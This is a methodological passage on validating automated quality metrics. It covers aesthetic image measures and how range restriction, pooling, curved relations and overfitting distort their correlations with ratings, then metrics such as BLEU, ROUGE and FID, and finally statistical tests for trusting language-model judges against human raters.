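The best check is to collect ratings for objects outside the original range. If a narrow range was the problem, the correlation will rise while the scatter around the fitted line, measured in rating points, stays about the same. A narrow range is unlikely to explain the weak correlation for Birkhoff's measure, since the vases' mean ratings already ran from 15 to 71 out of 100.

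Collections of photographs often have a narrow range of ratings because people don't enter ugly pictures in contests. Parraga and colleagues point to AVA, a popular research collection of about 250,000 contest photographs, in which most average ratings lie between 4.5 and 6.5 on a ten-point scale. To get a wider range, they gathered 5,684 photographs of nature and created ugly ones. Forty students used editing software to make 872 pictures as ugly as possible and another 919 as beautiful as possible. A program then applied the students' uglifying edits at random to 2,951 more. About 100 people online rated each picture from 1 (very ugly) to 5 (very beautiful).

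Among the unedited photographs, one measure of contrast had almost no correlation with the ratings (−0.004). Over the whole collection, the correlation was 0.22. Parraga and colleagues attribute the increase to the wider range, but the formula suggests another cause. Selection would have to reduce the spread to about 2 per cent of its original size to bring a correlation of 0.22 down to 0.004, and the unedited photographs were far more varied than that. The editing itself is a likelier cause. The students tended to lower the contrast to make a picture ugly and raise it to make one beautiful, so the new correlation partly reflects their methods. Adding photographs that were ugly to begin with would be a better test.

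### Curved relations

In the same study, the correlation between a measure of colourfulness and the ratings changed even more, from 0.20 among the unedited photographs to −0.22 over the whole collection. Range restriction can't reverse the sign of r when the relation is a straight line, because u in the formula is always positive. The students had made pictures ugly both by draining the colour and by exaggerating it, so very low ratings occurred at both ends of the colourfulness scale. The relation was therefore curved, and a single correlation coefficient described it badly.

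A correlation can even be zero when the metric determines the ratings completely. Suppose five objects have complexity scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and ratings of 2, 5, 6, 5 and 2. Pearson's r is exactly 0, and so is Spearman's coefficient, because a rank correlation also can't detect this kind of symmetric rise and fall. But r is 0.96 over the three simplest objects and −0.96 over the three most complex. A plot of the data would show the curve. With noisier data, a researcher can fit a straight line and a curve to half of the objects, then see which predicts the other half better.

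Many theories of beauty predict a peak of this kind, on the grounds that very simple things are boring and very complex ones confusing. In *Beauty and structural complexity* (2019), Lakhal, Darmon and colleagues looked for this peak using 12 computer-generated abstract images. Six were greyscale patterns that reminded some people of clouds or galaxies, and six showed black squares of various sizes on a white background. Each set ran from very simple to very complex. People compared all 15 pairs of images in a set, choosing the image they preferred from each pair.

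About 350 colleagues, students and relatives took part in an unpaid survey. In both sets, they liked the fourth and fifth images best, counting from the simplest. About 700 paid participants, recruited online, took part in two further surveys. The first gave noisy results, and Lakhal and colleagues suspected that some people had answered at random. In the second, they asked participants to guess which image most people would prefer, and warned that answers too far from the average would earn nothing. All three surveys showed a peak at intermediate complexity for the cloudlike images. For the squares, the evidence from the paid surveys was less clear.

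These surveys show fairly well which of the images people preferred. They are weaker evidence about complexity, because each set had only one image at each level. If the fourth image happened to be attractive for some other reason, testing several images at each level would reveal it, but asking another thousand people would not.

Lakhal and colleagues also proposed a metric that should rise and fall with preference. It divides a black-and-white version of the image into blocks, makes each block white, grey or black according to its share of black pixels, and measures how far a standard file format can compress the result. Random speckle turns into almost uniform grey, which compresses well, so the noisiest images get low scores. The metric peaked at the same points as preference in the surveys.

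The fit is weak evidence for the metric, however, because the researchers tuned it separately on each set. They used a block-size setting of 7 and a threshold of 0.23 for turning a block grey on the cloudlike images, but 13 and 0.12 on the squares. They also rescaled the metric's curve and shifted it up or down to match the preferences, which makes four adjustable numbers for six data points. A fairer test would have used the settings from the cloudlike images to predict the preferences for the squares.

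Phillips, Norman and Beers (2010), in *Fechner's Aesthetics Revisited*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They generated five sets of ten smooth three-dimensional shapes that looked like lumps of red granite. They measured complexity by how much the distance from the centre to the surface varied, which is zero for a sphere and larger for a bell pepper than for a potato. Each of 200 people saw one set printed on paper and picked the most attractive shape. The two most complex shapes received the most votes, followed by the simplest.

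A version of Birkhoff's formula, with symmetry as order, could explain why the simplest shape was popular but not why the most complex ones were. Phillips and colleagues considered whether even more complex shapes would have revealed a peak in popularity. They thought this was possible, but argued that viewers had seen the full range at once and that few natural objects are more complex. Seeing ten shapes together helps people compare them, but it doesn't show how they would react to a more complex one. A wider range also wouldn't explain the votes for the simplest shape.

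The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The most complex images in the French study by Lakhal and colleagues were close to random noise, while the most complex granite lumps were still smooth objects. The methods also differed. In the granite study, each person voted for only one shape, so the votes could come from one group that likes simple shapes and another that likes complex ones, even if nobody likes both extremes and dislikes the middle. Having each person rate all ten shapes would settle this. Until then, neither study justifies building a peak or a dip into a metric for other kinds of object.

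If the curve is well established, the metric is easy to fix. It can score how close an object's complexity is to the level people like best, rather than the complexity itself. But a researcher who finds that level from one set of ratings has to test the metric on another.

### When a weak metric is useful

A weak metric can be worth using when there are many candidates, mistakes do little harm, and the alternative is to choose at random. If someone keeps the top-scoring 100 of 1,000 pictures, a metric with a correlation of 0.20 raises the average rating of the pictures kept by about a third of a standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.48, the gain is 0.84 standard deviations. A weak correlation across single objects also matters less when comparing the averages of large groups, as long as the metric's errors don't favour one group.

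Finding the best picture is harder. Someone who discards the lower-scoring half of the 1,000 pictures will lose the best one about a quarter of the time if the metric's correlation with human ratings is 0.20, and about 4 per cent of the time if it is 0.48. Whether either risk is acceptable depends on how much better the best picture is than the next few, and on how much it would cost to have people look at all 1,000.

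Researchers can also learn something about perception from a correlation too weak for choosing between objects. For example, Swartz and colleagues found that people tended to prefer paintings with more variation between light and dark, though a gallery could not sensibly use this to decide which of two paintings to buy.

A metric used to choose between two objects should at least do better than asking one person. In the vase study, one person's ratings correlated at 0.64 on average with the mean of everyone else's, which corresponds to putting 72 pairs in 100 in the same order. A shop choosing between two such vases would do better to ask one person than to use Birkhoff's measure or Staudek's.

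## Interpreting a correlation that changes between samples

A metric that predicts ratings well in one study often predicts them badly in the next. Mather (2020), in *Aesthetic Image Statistics Vary with Artistic Genre*, cites one study in which measurements of paintings shared 3 to 8 per cent of their variance with people's ratings, and another in which a combination of two complexity measures shared 42 per cent. A gap like this can reflect a real difference in what people like about different pictures, but it can also result from chance or from how a researcher mixes pictures and ratings from different sources.

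### A link created by pooling

Mather analysed 476 paintings from 1435 to 2008, each by a different artist. He calculated three statistics for each painting. Spectral slope describes the balance between coarse and fine detail, and a steeper slope means coarse variation dominates. Fractal dimension measures how intricate the image is, from 0 to 3. Entropy measures how unpredictable the pixel values are, from 0 for a uniform field to 8. He calculated each one separately for luminance (light and dark), red against green, and blue against yellow, which made nine numbers per painting.

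Across all 476 paintings, luminance slope shared 22 per cent of its variance with the ratings, equivalent to a correlation of 0.47. Within the four largest genres, the shared variance was only 8.6 per cent for portraits, 3.3 per cent for groups of people, 1.0 per cent for abstracts and 1.4 per cent for landscapes.

A pooled correlation has one part from within the genres and another from differences between their averages:

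pooled r = r_within × √[(1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)] + r_between × √(g₁g₂)

Here g₁ is the share of the variance in slope that lies between genres, and g₂ is the same share for the ratings. Mather's test of differences between genres implies that g₁ is about 0.35. The correlations within genres average at most 0.21, even if they all have the same sign. The first part of the formula therefore contributes at most about 0.17, so at least 0.30 of the pooled correlation of 0.47 must come from differences between the genres' averages.

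The abstract paintings are the most likely source. Their slopes stood out from those of the other genres, and they came mainly from a different database. Viewers had rated the other paintings for beauty on a 100-point scale, but had rated the abstracts for the emotion they evoked, from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). Mather converted these emotion ratings to a 100-point scale, and the choice of conversion determines how high they are relative to the other ratings. Adding ten points to every abstract's rating would change the pooled correlation but not the correlation within any genre. If the 80 abstracts differed from the other paintings by two standard deviations in both slope and rating, the pooled correlation would be 0.36 even if slope and rating were unrelated within each group.

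Mather doesn't report the average rating for each genre, so we can only infer from the published figures that pooling created the link. Two of those figures are also inconsistent. His model of all nine statistics accounted for only 6.5 per cent of the variance in the full set, while luminance slope alone accounted for 22 per cent. He used partial least squares regression, which combines the statistics into a few weighted sums called components. The first component must account for at least the average of the nine statistics' separate shares, which is 12 per cent, so the two results can't both describe the same ratings. If the 22 per cent is wrong, there may be no link in the pooled data to explain.

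Pooling can mislead even when everyone answers the same question. *Subjective Ratings of Beauty and Aesthetics* (Hayn-Leichsenring, Lehmann and Redies, 2017) examined 1,614 oil paintings from the database that supplied Mather's beauty ratings. The strongest predictor of beauty ratings was the aspect ratio of the canvas, but among landscapes alone, neither aspect ratio nor any other measurement correlated significantly with the ratings. Landscapes are usually wide and portraits tall, and viewers preferred landscapes. When the paintings were sorted into three groups by rating, the best-liked group included 49 per cent of landscapes and 19 per cent of portraits of one person. Aspect ratio may therefore have predicted beauty ratings mainly because it differs between landscapes and portraits.

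A large group of failed images can also raise a correlation. *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (McCormack and Lomas, 2020) used 1,774 computer-generated images of forms that grow from simulated cells. Lomas, the artist who made them, had scored each one. A measure of complexity based on how far a program can compress the image had a correlation of 0.76 with his scores. But 251 of the images were empty, and he had given the all-black ones a score of 0. Any measure of complexity would give a black rectangle a low value, so part of the 0.76 comes from separating empty images from the rest, which can be done without a metric. The measure also worked better in some of Lomas's categories, such as "balloon" and "animal", than in others.

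### Reversals between genres

Mather concluded that people prefer higher entropy in landscapes and lower entropy in abstracts. The claim about landscapes is fairly well supported. Luminance entropy correlated at 0.46 with the ratings of 51 landscapes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.65. For the 80 abstracts, luminance entropy alone shared only 0.24 per cent of the variance in ratings, a correlation of about 0.05 in size. The negative relationship for abstracts comes from entropy's weight in a model with eight other, overlapping statistics. Entropy probably matters more for landscapes than for abstracts, but the study doesn't establish that it makes abstracts less attractive.

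The other reversal is in the correlation between luminance slope and rating. For the 133 portraits it was −0.29, with an interval from −0.44 to −0.13, so steeper slopes went with higher ratings. For nudes it was 0.49, so shallower slopes went with higher ratings, but there were only 14 nudes and the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.81.

The gap between these two correlations would be statistically significant if Mather had predicted it, but he did not. Comparing each pair of the eight genres on each of the nine statistics gives 252 comparisons, and about two of them should show a gap this large by chance. The result is a good reason to rate more nudes before deciding whether to build a separate metric for them.

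Groups of raters require similar care. Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues calculated how each of their 131 participants' ratings correlated with the measurements, then used these correlations to sort the participants into three clusters. The clusters differed significantly on every measurement, but this was almost inevitable because they were formed from the same correlations. Like the groups of viewers that Mallon and colleagues formed, these clusters need testing on a second set of paintings.

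### Small groups with many predictors

Mather's nine-statistic models seemed to fit much better within genres than over the whole collection. For nudes, the model accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Mather took the better fits as a sign that subject matter should be considered, but the smaller size of the groups explains most of the improvement.

Nine columns of random numbers account on average for 9/(n − 1) of the variance in n ratings, or 69 per cent for 14 paintings. Mather limited each model to the number of components needed to reach 85 per cent of the best possible fit. Under that rule, random numbers would still account for at least 59 per cent of the variance on average. The table compares this minimum with his results.

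| Genre | Paintings | Variance the model accounted for | Minimum average for random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudes | 14 | 75% | 59% |
| Buildings | 16 | 55% | 51% |
| Animals | 17 | 46% | 48% |
| Still lifes | 29 | 34% | 27% |
| Landscapes | 51 | 22% | 15% |
| Abstracts | 80 | 13% | 10% |
| Groups of people | 131 | 11% | 6% |
| Portraits | 133 | 19% | 6% |

The fit mostly gets worse as the number of paintings increases, as it would if the models were fitting noise. The clearest exception is portraits, whose model accounted for three times as much variance as random numbers would.

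Swartz and colleagues, including Mather, applied the same kind of regression to larger samples from the same database and got smaller figures than Mather's own study. Their figure for 519 portraits was 5.8 per cent, less than a third of Mather's 19 per cent for 133. For 276 landscapes it was 12.2 per cent, compared with his 22 per cent for 51, though this still exceeded the 7.9 per cent threshold from shuffled ratings. The two studies used somewhat different statistics, so overfitting may not account for the whole drop.

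The two studies partly agree on which statistics matter. Luminance slope was important for portraits in both. For landscapes, Swartz and colleagues found that variation in luminance mattered, rather than entropy, but paintings with a wide spread of light and dark tend to have high entropy too. Because both studies drew on the same ratings, their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### A more consistent measure

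Edge-orientation entropy has a better record across different kinds of image. Grebenkina, Brachmann and colleagues (2018), in *Edge-Orientation Entropy Predicts Preference for Diverse Types of Man-Made Images*, sorted the edges in each picture into 24 directions and calculated

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of edge strength in each direction. A plain façade whose edges fall equally into four directions scores 2. If ornaments spread the edges evenly over all 24, the score rises to its maximum of 4.585. This is first-order entropy. A second-order version measures how far the direction of one edge is independent of the direction of others elsewhere in the picture.

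The next table shows how much of the variance in average ratings the entropy measures together accounted for, after adjusting for the number of predictors. Raters judged how much they liked the simple shapes and how pleasant or pleasing the other images were.

| Images | Number | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | 180 types | 58% |
| Building façades | 50 | 48% |
| Patterns of 40 lines | 100 | 42% |
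| Geometric ornaments | 100 | 10% |
| Album covers | 150 | 4.5% |
| Interiors of rooms | 200 | 4.4% |

All six results were statistically significant, but the largest was 13 times the smallest. The same 27 people rated both façades and album covers, so a change of raters can't explain the gap between the two. Grebenkina and colleagues suggest that people judge façades mainly by their visual structure, whereas feelings about the music may influence their ratings of covers. Music genre and the image measurements together accounted for 25 per cent of the variance in how interesting raters found the covers, mostly because they found heavy metal covers interesting. The two entropies alone accounted for 2.4 per cent.

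The album covers' entropies clustered near the maximum, and this narrow range probably also weakened the correlation. The effect was generally strongest where entropies varied widely.

The direction of the effect was less consistent than the totals suggest. Higher first-order entropy was associated with higher ratings for simple shapes, façades and interiors, but with slightly lower ratings for the line patterns. People rated ornaments with higher second-order entropy as more pleasing but less harmonious. For album covers, second-order entropy had no significant relation to the ratings on its own, but it had a negative weight once the model included first-order entropy. When two predictors are this strongly correlated (0.97 for façades), the sign of one predictor's weight is a poor guide to what people like.

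The line patterns provide the best evidence that entropy itself affects ratings. A program moved and rotated the same set of lines until the second-order entropy reached a chosen value, so the patterns differed only in layout. This entropy, measured between edges far apart, accounted for 19 per cent of the variance in ratings of how pleasing the patterns were and 50 per cent in ratings of how harmonious they were.

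The same experiment reversed the well-known preference for curves. People had liked curved versions of the simple shapes better than angular ones, but on average they found the angular line patterns more pleasing. *Aesthetic Perception of Line Patterns*, a follow-up from 2020, also reports that the features that predict ratings of lines differ from those that predict ratings of textures.

### Metrics for generated text and images

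Correlations for text metrics are just as unstable. Ehud Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU to help developers assess translation systems, as Papineni and colleagues had intended, but not to evaluate other kinds of text, to evaluate single texts or to test scientific hypotheses.

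Later work has mostly narrowed that conclusion. Mathur and colleagues' 2020 study of outlier systems weakened the case for using BLEU to compare the best translation systems. For text in general, Oliva and colleagues reviewed research on BLEU, its successors and language models used as judges, and found no metric that was reliable everywhere. The language models' correlations with human ratings also vary by task.

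The version of a metric that agrees best with human ratings on one collection may not do so on the next, as studies of ROUGE show. ROUGE scores a summary by the words or word sequences it shares with a human-written one. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-4 counts sequences of four. In a 2013 study of news summaries, ROUGE-1 was the weakest version and ROUGE-4 the strongest. In a 2016 study of scientific articles, versions that count longer sequences did better, ROUGE-3 in particular. But in a 2017 study of another collection, ROUGE-1 correlated best with human judgements.

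Such studies differed in more than the subject of their texts. Metrics correlated better with human ratings on documents that were easy to summarise. When researchers replaced the reference summaries in a news collection with ones by freelance writers, a version of ROUGE correlated better with ratings of faithfulness to the source. The correlation also depended on which quality people rated. A 2005 study found that automatic metrics measured whether a text conveyed the right content better than they measured its fluency, while a 2009 study of weather forecasts found that most metrics tracked fluency better than accuracy.

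Jekaterina Novikova and colleagues found in 2017 that word-matching metrics could identify poor systems but struggled to separate medium-quality from high-quality output, so a metric's correlation with human ratings can fall simply because the systems being tested have improved.

This happened with image generators. The usual metric, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A neural network called Inception converts each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the two sets' average features, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, then

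FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)]

For a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the averages for real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If a feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images, and an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in generated ones, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Lower scores are better, but a generator could in principle score 0 by matching the averages and covariances of the real images' features, even if people found its images strange.

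George Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics*, had people judge the realism of images from many generators and compared the results with 17 metrics. No metric correlated strongly with the human judgements. People rated images from diffusion models as highly realistic, but FID did not reflect this. Stein and colleagues partly blamed FID's reliance on Inception, and recommended using features from a newer network, DINOv2.

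In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Sadeep Jayasumana and colleagues also found that FID contradicted human raters. They proposed a replacement that uses features from another network, CLIP, and doesn't assume that the features are normally distributed. Two groups have now found the same fault independently. But evidence that a new metric works for generators from 2023 or 2024 doesn't show that it works for later ones, which may fail in different ways.

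### Testing a metric across domains

A domain is any group in which the relation between metric and rating might differ, such as a genre of painting, a type of text or a generation of systems. The researcher should choose the domains before looking at the correlations, and ask raters the same question on the same scale in every domain. A plot of ratings against scores, with a different colour for each domain, will often reveal when a pooled correlation comes from a gap between two domains rather than a relation within them.

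The next step is to fit a separate line in each domain:

predicted rating = a + b × (score − domain's average score)

Here a is the domain's average rating, and b is the number of rating points gained for each extra point on the metric. Subtracting the domain's average score removes differences between domains from the estimate of b. It helps to compare slopes as well as correlations because, if the relation is a straight line, a narrow range of scores leaves the slope about the same. When some domains have few objects, a multilevel model, which estimates all the slopes together, can pull the least certain ones towards the average. The slope for 14 nudes would then move much more than the slope for 133 portraits.

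A metric with adjustable weights also needs a test on whole domains that were not used to fit it. Splitting the paintings at random is not enough, because every genre then appears on both sides of the split and the model can score well by learning which genres people like. To test a metric on portraits, the researcher should fit it without any portraits, then repeat this for each of the other genres. A rule learned from one genre can fail on another. If someone had learned from Mather's nudes that a shallower slope is better and ranked his portraits by that rule, the correlation of −0.29 implies that only about 41 pairs in 100 would have been in the right order.

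The report of the results should include the spread to expect in a new domain as well as the average. One way is to convert each domain's correlation to z with Fisher's transformation and calculate a prediction interval:

average z ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of domains, s is the standard deviation of their z values, and t comes from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For example, Grebenkina and colleagues' figures imply correlations between first-order entropy and liking or pleasantness of 0.75 for simple shapes, 0.70 for façades, 0.21 for interiors, about 0.09 for album covers and −0.21 for line patterns. The average z is 0.39, s is 0.51 and t is 2.78. Converted back to correlations, the 95 per cent interval for a sixth kind of image runs from −0.83 to 0.96. The sign for album covers is uncertain, but it makes little difference to this interval.

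An interval that wide is almost useless for predicting the correlation for the sixth kind of image, even though the five correlations are based on hundreds of images. Rating more façades would hardly narrow it. It would help more to test other kinds of image, or to find a measurable condition that explains why the correlations differ, such as how widely the entropy values are spread.

The researcher should repeat the test when the objects being rated come from new systems. If the old correlation of 0.50 is well established, about 70 newly rated objects are enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 0.20. Including some objects from the earlier study helps to explain a fall. If the correlation has dropped for the old objects too, the raters or the instructions have probably changed. If it has dropped only for the new ones, it is more likely that the metric does not suit the new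 systems or that their outputs are too similar in quality.

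## Validating automated graders

Programs were scoring essays in large exams well before language models could, and testing organisations had explicit rules for deciding when a program was good enough. David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the American organisation ETS published an influential set of rules in 2012, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. The program's scores must agree with a trained human rater's at a weighted kappa of at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters. The program's average score must also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, and within 0.10 for any subgroup of test-takers, such as speakers of one native language.

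Each rule detects faults that the others miss. If two human raters reach a kappa of 0.85 and the program reaches 0.72 with a human, the program passes the first rule, but its agreement is too far below that between the humans. If the humans reach only 0.74 and the program 0.68, the gap is small, but the scores are too noisy to use. The subgroup rule matters because errors can cancel out. A program that scores a fifth of test-takers 0.20 standard deviations too low and everyone else 0.05 too high has exactly the right average, and its correlation with human scores will hardly fall.

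### Kappa

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose a human and a program each pass 90 of 100 essays and give the same verdict on 90.

| | Program passes | Program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 85 | 5 |
| Human fails | 5 | 5 |

Agreement of 90 per cent sounds good, but the program caught only half of the essays that the human failed. If both sides had handed out their verdicts at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

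κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond what would be expected by chance. If a program and a human each pass 90 per cent of the essays and agree on 90 per cent of them, the expected chance agreement is 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A program that passed every essay would also agree with the human 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be 0. Kappa also depends on the pass rate. If the program and the human each passed only half of the essays, 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80, so kappas from collections with different pass rates aren't directly comparable.

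Essays usually receive a score rather than a pass or fail, and a program that is one point out has done better than one that is three points out. Quadratic weighted kappa therefore uses squared differences:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores of an essay) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

Unlike a correlation, weighted kappa falls when the program or the human raters score more generously than the other. Suppose the program's scores and the human scores have the same average, a standard deviation of one point each and a correlation of 0.75. Weighted kappa is then also 0.75. If the program becomes half a point more generous on every essay, the correlation stays at 0.75 but weighted kappa drops to 0.67.

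### A procedure for language-model judges

A language-model judge needs the same checks and a few more, because rewording the prompt can change its behaviour. Oliva and colleagues report that different prompts for rating the same quality can produce different scores. The researcher should settle the rubric, prompt, model version and settings on one set of cases, then test the judge on another. Choosing the best of five prompts and reporting its result on the cases used to choose it makes the judge look better than it is.

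The test cases should resemble those the judge will grade, including the proportion of bad ones. But when failures are rare, the judge's detection rate is hard to estimate precisely. If 100 cases contain ten failures and the judge catches five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 24 to 76 per cent. Including extra cases that are likely to fail helps, with the results then weighted back to the real proportions.

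Several people should rate each case, and the researcher should measure how often the automated grader and a held-out human each agree with the majority of the other humans. Many studies instead compare the grader's agreement with the human majority to the agreement between two individual humans. That comparison favours the grader because a majority is less noisy than one person. Suppose the grader and each human independently give the correct yes-or-no answer 80 per cent of the time. Two humans then agree on 68 per cent of cases, while the grader agrees with the majority of three humans on 74 per cent, so it looks better than a human although it is equally accurate.

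*L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models used in second-language teaching, compared automated judges with human raters on individual criteria. Practitioners scored a model's answers to 48 tasks on 875 criteria in all, and three judge models then scored the same answers on the same criteria. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed best with the practitioners under every version of the prompt, ahead of two Claude models, even though one of these had written the answers. The judges also scored reference answers written by experts. A judge that marks down many good reference answers is probably too strict or misapplies the rubric, but a judge that passes everything would score perfectly on this check.

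### Testing for known biases

A bias test changes one feature that should not affect an answer's score, such as length, and keeps everything else the same. Comparing the scores of long and short answers without this control would not show whether the grader is biased, because the long answers might be better.

To test for bias from answer order, researchers show the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their positions. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict after a swap in only 65 per cent of pairs, and the first Claude model in 24 per cent. Some of these reversals could be random, since a judge may contradict itself even when nothing changes. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this self-inconsistency across several tasks. Repeating some pairs in the same order gives a baseline for it. If 5 per cent of verdicts change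 on repetition and 20 per cent change after a swap, order accounts for most of the reversals. A common remedy is to run both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and the first Claude model each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. These models are old and the test was small, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges, but the test takes little effort to repeat on each new one.

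A judge's preference for its own style is harder to isolate. The researcher can have the judge's model rewrite answers written by people without changing their content, but the rewriting may improve them, so people need to rate both versions too. If the judge scores the rewritten versions 0.8 points higher and people score them 0.3 points higher, the estimated bias is 0.5 points.

### The alternative annotator test

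Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with a held-out human into a statistical test. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the LLM judge or the omitted annotator agrees better with the remaining ones. Suppose Anna, Ben and the judge call an answer helpful, and Cara calls it unhelpful. When the test leaves out Cara, the judge agrees with both remaining annotators and Cara agrees with neither, so the judge wins. When it leaves out Anna, she and the judge both agree with Ben but not with Cara, so they tie, and the tie counts as a win for both. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, though stricter versions can need 150.

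Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test includes an allowance, ε, that lets a judge pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 when the humans are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose the judge does at least as well as Anna on 80 of 100 items, and Anna does at least as well as the judge on 85. Anna is ahead by 0.05. With an allowance of 0.2, a t-test shows that the true gap is very probably smaller than the allowance (t = −2.5), so the judge "wins" against Anna. With an allowance of 0.1, the same data are inconclusive (t = −0.8). The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

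Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Raw accuracy alone can't show whether a model passes. GPT-4o passed on a task that sorted pairs of words into 16 kinds of relation, even though it matched the human majority only 38 per cent of the time, because the humans often disagreed with each other too. It failed on a comparison of chatbot conversations, where it matched the majority 68 per cent of the time.

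Whether a model passed also varied within a single task. For images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether the border was irregular. An average over all the questions would have hidden this difference from a clinic that mainly needed to know about borders.

### Results with models from 2026

The original test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program draws a random sample of items and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, before and after the swap, and repeats this 300 times. The judge passes if the test rejects, at the 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that the swap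 raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by 10 per cent or more.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every kind of data, so they tested 201 combinations of model and dataset. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of them, or 35 per cent. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95, or 47 per cent, but that figure is biased upward because the prompts were chosen after seeing the results. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with a prompt that included a few examples, and on 12 with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17 with its best prompts, the same number as Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

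Omar and colleagues could check whether passing meant being accurate for one dataset, a set of small photographs whose subjects are known. A typical annotator labels 94 per cent of them correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of these passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

A pass is much less informative when people barely agree. A panel of three ratings contains three pairs. After the swap, one pair is still between two humans and the other two are between a human and the judge. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, then

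new alpha ≈ (human–human alpha + 2 × judge–human alpha) / 3

This formula and the 10 per cent limit give a rough minimum for how well a judge must agree with people. If the humans' alpha is 0.60, the judge's alpha with them must exceed 0.54. If the humans' alpha is 0.20, the judge needs only 0.08, less than half the humans' agreement with each other. At 0.10 the minimum falls below zero, so even random labels can pass. This is consistent with Omar and colleagues' simulations, in which a random judge never passed when human agreement was above 0.10.

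They recommend using the test only when the humans' alpha is at least 0.20. At least five of their 20 datasets fall below that, so at least one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 16 passes must come from data on which a pass means little. Most of the datasets in which people chose between AI outputs fell below 0.20, and comparing such outputs is one of the main things developers use judges for.

### Items on which people agree

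An overall agreement figure can also hide mistakes on easy cases. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined a task in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Across the whole MNLI dataset, Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the human majority (alpha 0.72) slightly more than the humans agreed with each other (0.70). But on the 58 per cent of items where all five people gave the same answer, the model's alpha with them was only 0.83, compared with 1 for the humans.

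When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a judge that answers at random always matches one of them, so on that item it agrees with people better than they agree with each other. A large share of disputed items therefore makes any judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for disputed and undisputed items.

Their comparison overstates the gap on the undisputed items, because selecting items on which all five people agree guarantees the humans a perfect score. It is fairer to select items on which four people agree and see how often the fifth person and the model match them. The published percentages imply that on MNLI the fifth person would match the other four about 92 per cent of the time and the model 88 per cent, a gap of 4 points rather than 11. On SNLI, a similar collection, the figures are about 91 and 80 per cent, so the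 model was clearly worse than a person on the clearer cases there. The model is also old and ran on borrowed prompts, so the calculation is more useful as a method than as evidence about current judges.

### More than one defensible answer

Human raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. A rater might think a sarcastic comment could reasonably be called either toxic or harmless, but a form that offers only "yes" and "no" makes them pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It distorts the choice of judge model when people and models tend to pick differently in such cases.

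Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear and the other 40 could reasonably be called toxic or not. People answer "not toxic" for those 40 when they are forced to choose. Judge A labels all 60 clear comments correctly and calls the other 40 toxic, so it agrees with people on 60 per cent. Judge B labels only 40 of the clear comments correctly but calls the 40 arguable ones not toxic, so it agrees on 80 per cent and looks better. A moderator who wants to remove everything that people would accept calling toxic should still prefer judge A, because it makes the right decision on all 100 comments while judge B does so on only 40.

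Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a "response set". They prove that researchers can't recover this information from forced choices, even if the raters make no mistakes. Adding a "both are reasonable" option would also preserve it. Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, the judge selected by the usual method performed up to 31 per cent worse than the one selected with response sets.

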